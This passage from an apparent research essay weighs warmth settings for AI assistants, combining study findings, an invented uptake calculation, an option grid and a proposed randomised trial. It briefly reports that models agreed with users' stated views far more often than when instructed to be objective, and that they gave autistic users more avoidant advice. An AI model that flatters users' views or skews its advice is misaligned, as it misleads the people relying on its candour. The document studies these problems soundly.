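A menu relies on people being able to say what kind of help they want. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where this is hard. The researchers collected 345,000 answers from six models to requests for social advice, some of which mentioned that the user was autistic. The models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance when a request mentioned autism. Some of the 11 autistic people the researchers interviewed found such advice affirming, while others found it infantilising.

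One remedy the researchers consider is a slider between comforting advice and advice that encourages people to take opportunities. But they object that it could shift the burden of the decision to people who may not know what kind of support they need when they ask for help.

This objection is strong when a user is distressed while choosing. It is weaker if she chooses a setting on a calm day, although that setting will still apply when she is upset. Some patients respond to this problem by leaving the decision to their doctor, and the nearest equivalent for an AI user is to keep the default. The objection is therefore a reason to choose the default carefully and let people ignore the menu, but not to remove the menu.

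Ibrahim and colleagues also doubt that style options are enough, and think preventing harm will depend mainly on changing the models. But their evidence comes from people who chose without any explanation of the differences, so it counts mainly against unexplained menus.

Wohn and colleagues also suggest showing users how often a model would give each possible answer, and why. A settings page could similarly show sample replies at each level of warmth. It could also ask follow-up questions, but each one would add to the burden it was meant to reduce.

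### Preferences that change with use

A setting may change the preferences by which the user later judges it. *Constructive Alignment* argues that people form preferences partly by using things, choosing them and even answering questions about them. People often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Actively choosing warmth could therefore create some of the satisfaction that a researcher later takes as proof of a good choice.

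Kirk and colleagues found that wanting and liking can also move in opposite directions. People became more attached to the warmer versions even as those versions lost their appeal. Averaged over the month, they reported more sadness when conversations ended than people with colder versions, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. A company that counted only how many people kept a warm setting would miss this.

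The evidence that chatbots can change deeper values is weaker. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that were still present about two weeks later, but in a sample of only 53 young adults.

A change of opinion can reflect learning rather than distortion. Shi and colleagues found that people who had wanted to talk to a human, but got an AI, came to think as highly of its emotional support as people who had chosen AI did before they started. They may have learned something about AI. A later judgment is better than an earlier one if the person has learned more, but not if she has only got used to what she had.

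Researchers can still judge a setting despite this objection if they record what people want before and after using it. If both sets of priorities favour the same level of warmth, it doesn't matter which set the researchers use. If the two conflict, the researchers can show the user her earlier priorities and ask whether she endorses the change. They should ask about lasting goals as well as immediate wants. Ruth's wish for a profitable bakery is less likely to change with her assistant's tone than her enjoyment of praise is.

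### An illustrative calculation of uptake and defaults

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose the default level of warmth suits 50% of users and 10% of users choose a level for themselves. Of those who choose, 87.5% end up with a level that suits them, which is 50% multiplied by the clinical ratio of 1.75. Out of 100 users, 90 keep the default, and it suits 45 of them. Another 8.75 choose a level that suits them, so the total is 53.75%. In general:

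total = default's share + uptake × (choosers' share − default's share)

If the default suited 60% of users, the total would be 62.75%. Improving the default by 10 points therefore adds 9 points to the total. To gain as much with the original default, the company would have to raise uptake from 10% to 34%.

Now suppose that uptake is 20% in one group and 5% in another. With the original default, 57.5% of the first group and 51.9% of the second have a suitable setting, a gap of about 5.6 points. The table shows how the results change with other assumptions:

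| Default suits | Choosers with a suitable level | Total at 10% uptake | Total at 20% uptake | Total at 5% uptake | Gap between 20% and 5% uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 53.75% | 57.5% | 51.9% | 5.6 points |
| 60% | 87.5% | 62.75% | 65.5% | 61.4% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 65% | 51.5% | 53% | 50.75% | 2.25 points |
| 50% | 40% | 49% | 48% | 49.5% | −1.5 points |

The 65% row is more realistic than the 87.5% rows because it uses the ratio of about 1.3 from trials that looked at whether choices matched values. In the last row, choosers do worse than the default. This could happen if many people, like Ruth, chose a level that felt pleasant but worked against their priorities. The group that used the menu more would then be slightly worse off.

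The formula also assumes that the default would have suited choosers as often as anyone else. If it suited none of the 10% who choose, the first total would rise to 58.75%, because only people who needed a different level would be using the menu. If it suited all of them, the total would fall to 48.75%, because some would have switched away from a level that was right for them.

A better default can also widen the gap. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the improved default suits 70% of the group with high uptake but only 50% of the other. The default still suits 60% of users overall, but the gap grows to nearly 22 points. A company could cause this by basing its default on the ratings of its most enthusiastic users.

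### A draft option grid for warmth

A grid for the warmth setting could look like this. Each cell is marked to show whether current evidence can fill it.

| Question | Less warmth | Default | More warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will it sound? | Known: plainer | Known: the usual tone | Known: friendlier |
| Will it get more facts wrong? | Partly known: probably no more than Default | Partly known: it makes some errors | Partly known: probably a few more, especially if you are sad or mistaken |
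| Will it tell me when my plan has a flaw? | Unknown | Partly known: not reliably | Unknown |
| Will I enjoy using it? | Partly known: perhaps less at first, but it may grow on you | Partly known: most people like some warmth | Partly known: perhaps more at first, but this may fade |
| Could it affect other people in my life? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can I change it later? | Known: yes | Known: yes | Known: yes |

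Only 6 of the 18 cells are fully known, and users could fill those in by trying the control. The answers about facts come from experiments that made 2024 models warmer or colder. A company could replace "a few more" with a number by running the same tests on its own assistant at each level.

The row about flawed plans matters most to Ruth and has the least evidence. Naveed and Fain found that an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 54.8% when instructed to be objective. This suggests that Default may not be fully candid. But their other versions were instructed to be sycophantic, which isn't the same as warm, so the results can't fill the cells for Less and More.

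The answers about enjoyment rely on the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which moderately warm versions were the most popular. Those versions' replies also included jokes, simulated emotions and claims of personal experience, so changing only the tone might have smaller effects.

A company should write "unknown" in the rows it can't fill instead of leaving them out. Otherwise the grid would mainly cover tone and enjoyment, and extra warmth would seem to have almost no drawbacks.

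### A trial of the explained menu

A company could test all four predictions on new users of its assistant. Before seeing any menu, participants would divide 100 points among candour, kindness and other qualities they might want. The company would then assign them at random to one of five groups:

| Group | What users get | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden menu | The present menu in the settings page, with Default on | 2,000 |
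| Plain menu | The present menu at sign-up, with Default pre-selected | 2,000 |
| Explained menu | The option grid at sign-up, with Default pre-selected | 2,000 |
| Explained menu, other default | The option grid at sign-up, with Less pre-selected | 600 |
| Explained active choice | The option grid at sign-up, with nothing pre-selected | 600 |

Comparing the plain and explained menus would test the predictions about informed choice and regret. Comparing the explained menu that pre-selects Default with the one that pre-selects Less would test the default effect. Pre-selecting Less is safer than pre-selecting More, which could expose people to extra errors they hadn't chosen to risk. Usage records from the hidden-menu group would show whether uptake differs by education.

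The main outcome would be whether each user both passes a short knowledge test at sign-up and picks the level that best fits her points. The researchers would also report knowledge and fit separately. To judge fit, they would first have to measure how candid the assistant is at each level. They could add the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice to compare their results with those from medicine. According to *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, 6 of the 13 studies that reported on agreement between values and choices used this measure.

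Participants would also ask the assistant for feedback on a plan in which the researchers had hidden a serious flaw. The researchers would record whether the assistant pointed out the flaw and whether the user corrected it. This would measure a setting's drawback directly, without relying on users to notice it.

Participants would answer the regret scale after one month and again after six, when they would also divide their 100 points again. A shorter trial could end while the appeal of warmth was still fading. Kirk and colleagues lost 11% of participants in four weeks, and Velez and colleagues lost 19% in eight, so a six-month trial should allow for about 30% dropout.

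**Sample size.** To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For a rise in informed choice from 30% to 40%, this gives 10.5 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 470. Testing whether people with and without degrees benefit differently by 10 points takes about four times as many, which is why the larger groups have 2,000. In the hidden-menu group, detecting uptake of 15% among people with degrees and 10% among others would take about 910 of each.

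A trial measuring regret would need fewer people. Regret scores had a standard deviation of 19.6 in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*. With that spread, if there is really no difference between groups, about 400 people per group would be enough to show that the average difference is under 5 points. Akbulut and colleagues planned for a similar number, 380 per group, in their trial of personalised AI. Detecting a fall of 1.23 points, as seen in the clinical trials, would take about 5,300 people per group.

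The main comparison should include everyone in each group, whether or not they read the explanation. Researchers can then estimate the effect on readers, as Velez and colleagues did for people who encountered their chatbot's arguments. If the explanation raised informed choice by 10 points overall and half the group read it, the gain among readers would be about 20 points, assuming it had no effect on anyone else. Outside researchers should register the analysis in advance and hold the data, because the company has an interest in the result.

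After the six-month survey, the company could randomly choose half of the participants, give them a different level of warmth for two weeks with their consent, and then ask everyone to choose again. If people tended to choose whatever level they had just used, keeping a setting would be poor evidence that it suited them. If most of those who switched went back to their earlier level, that would suggest a more stable preference, though six months of use might have helped form it.
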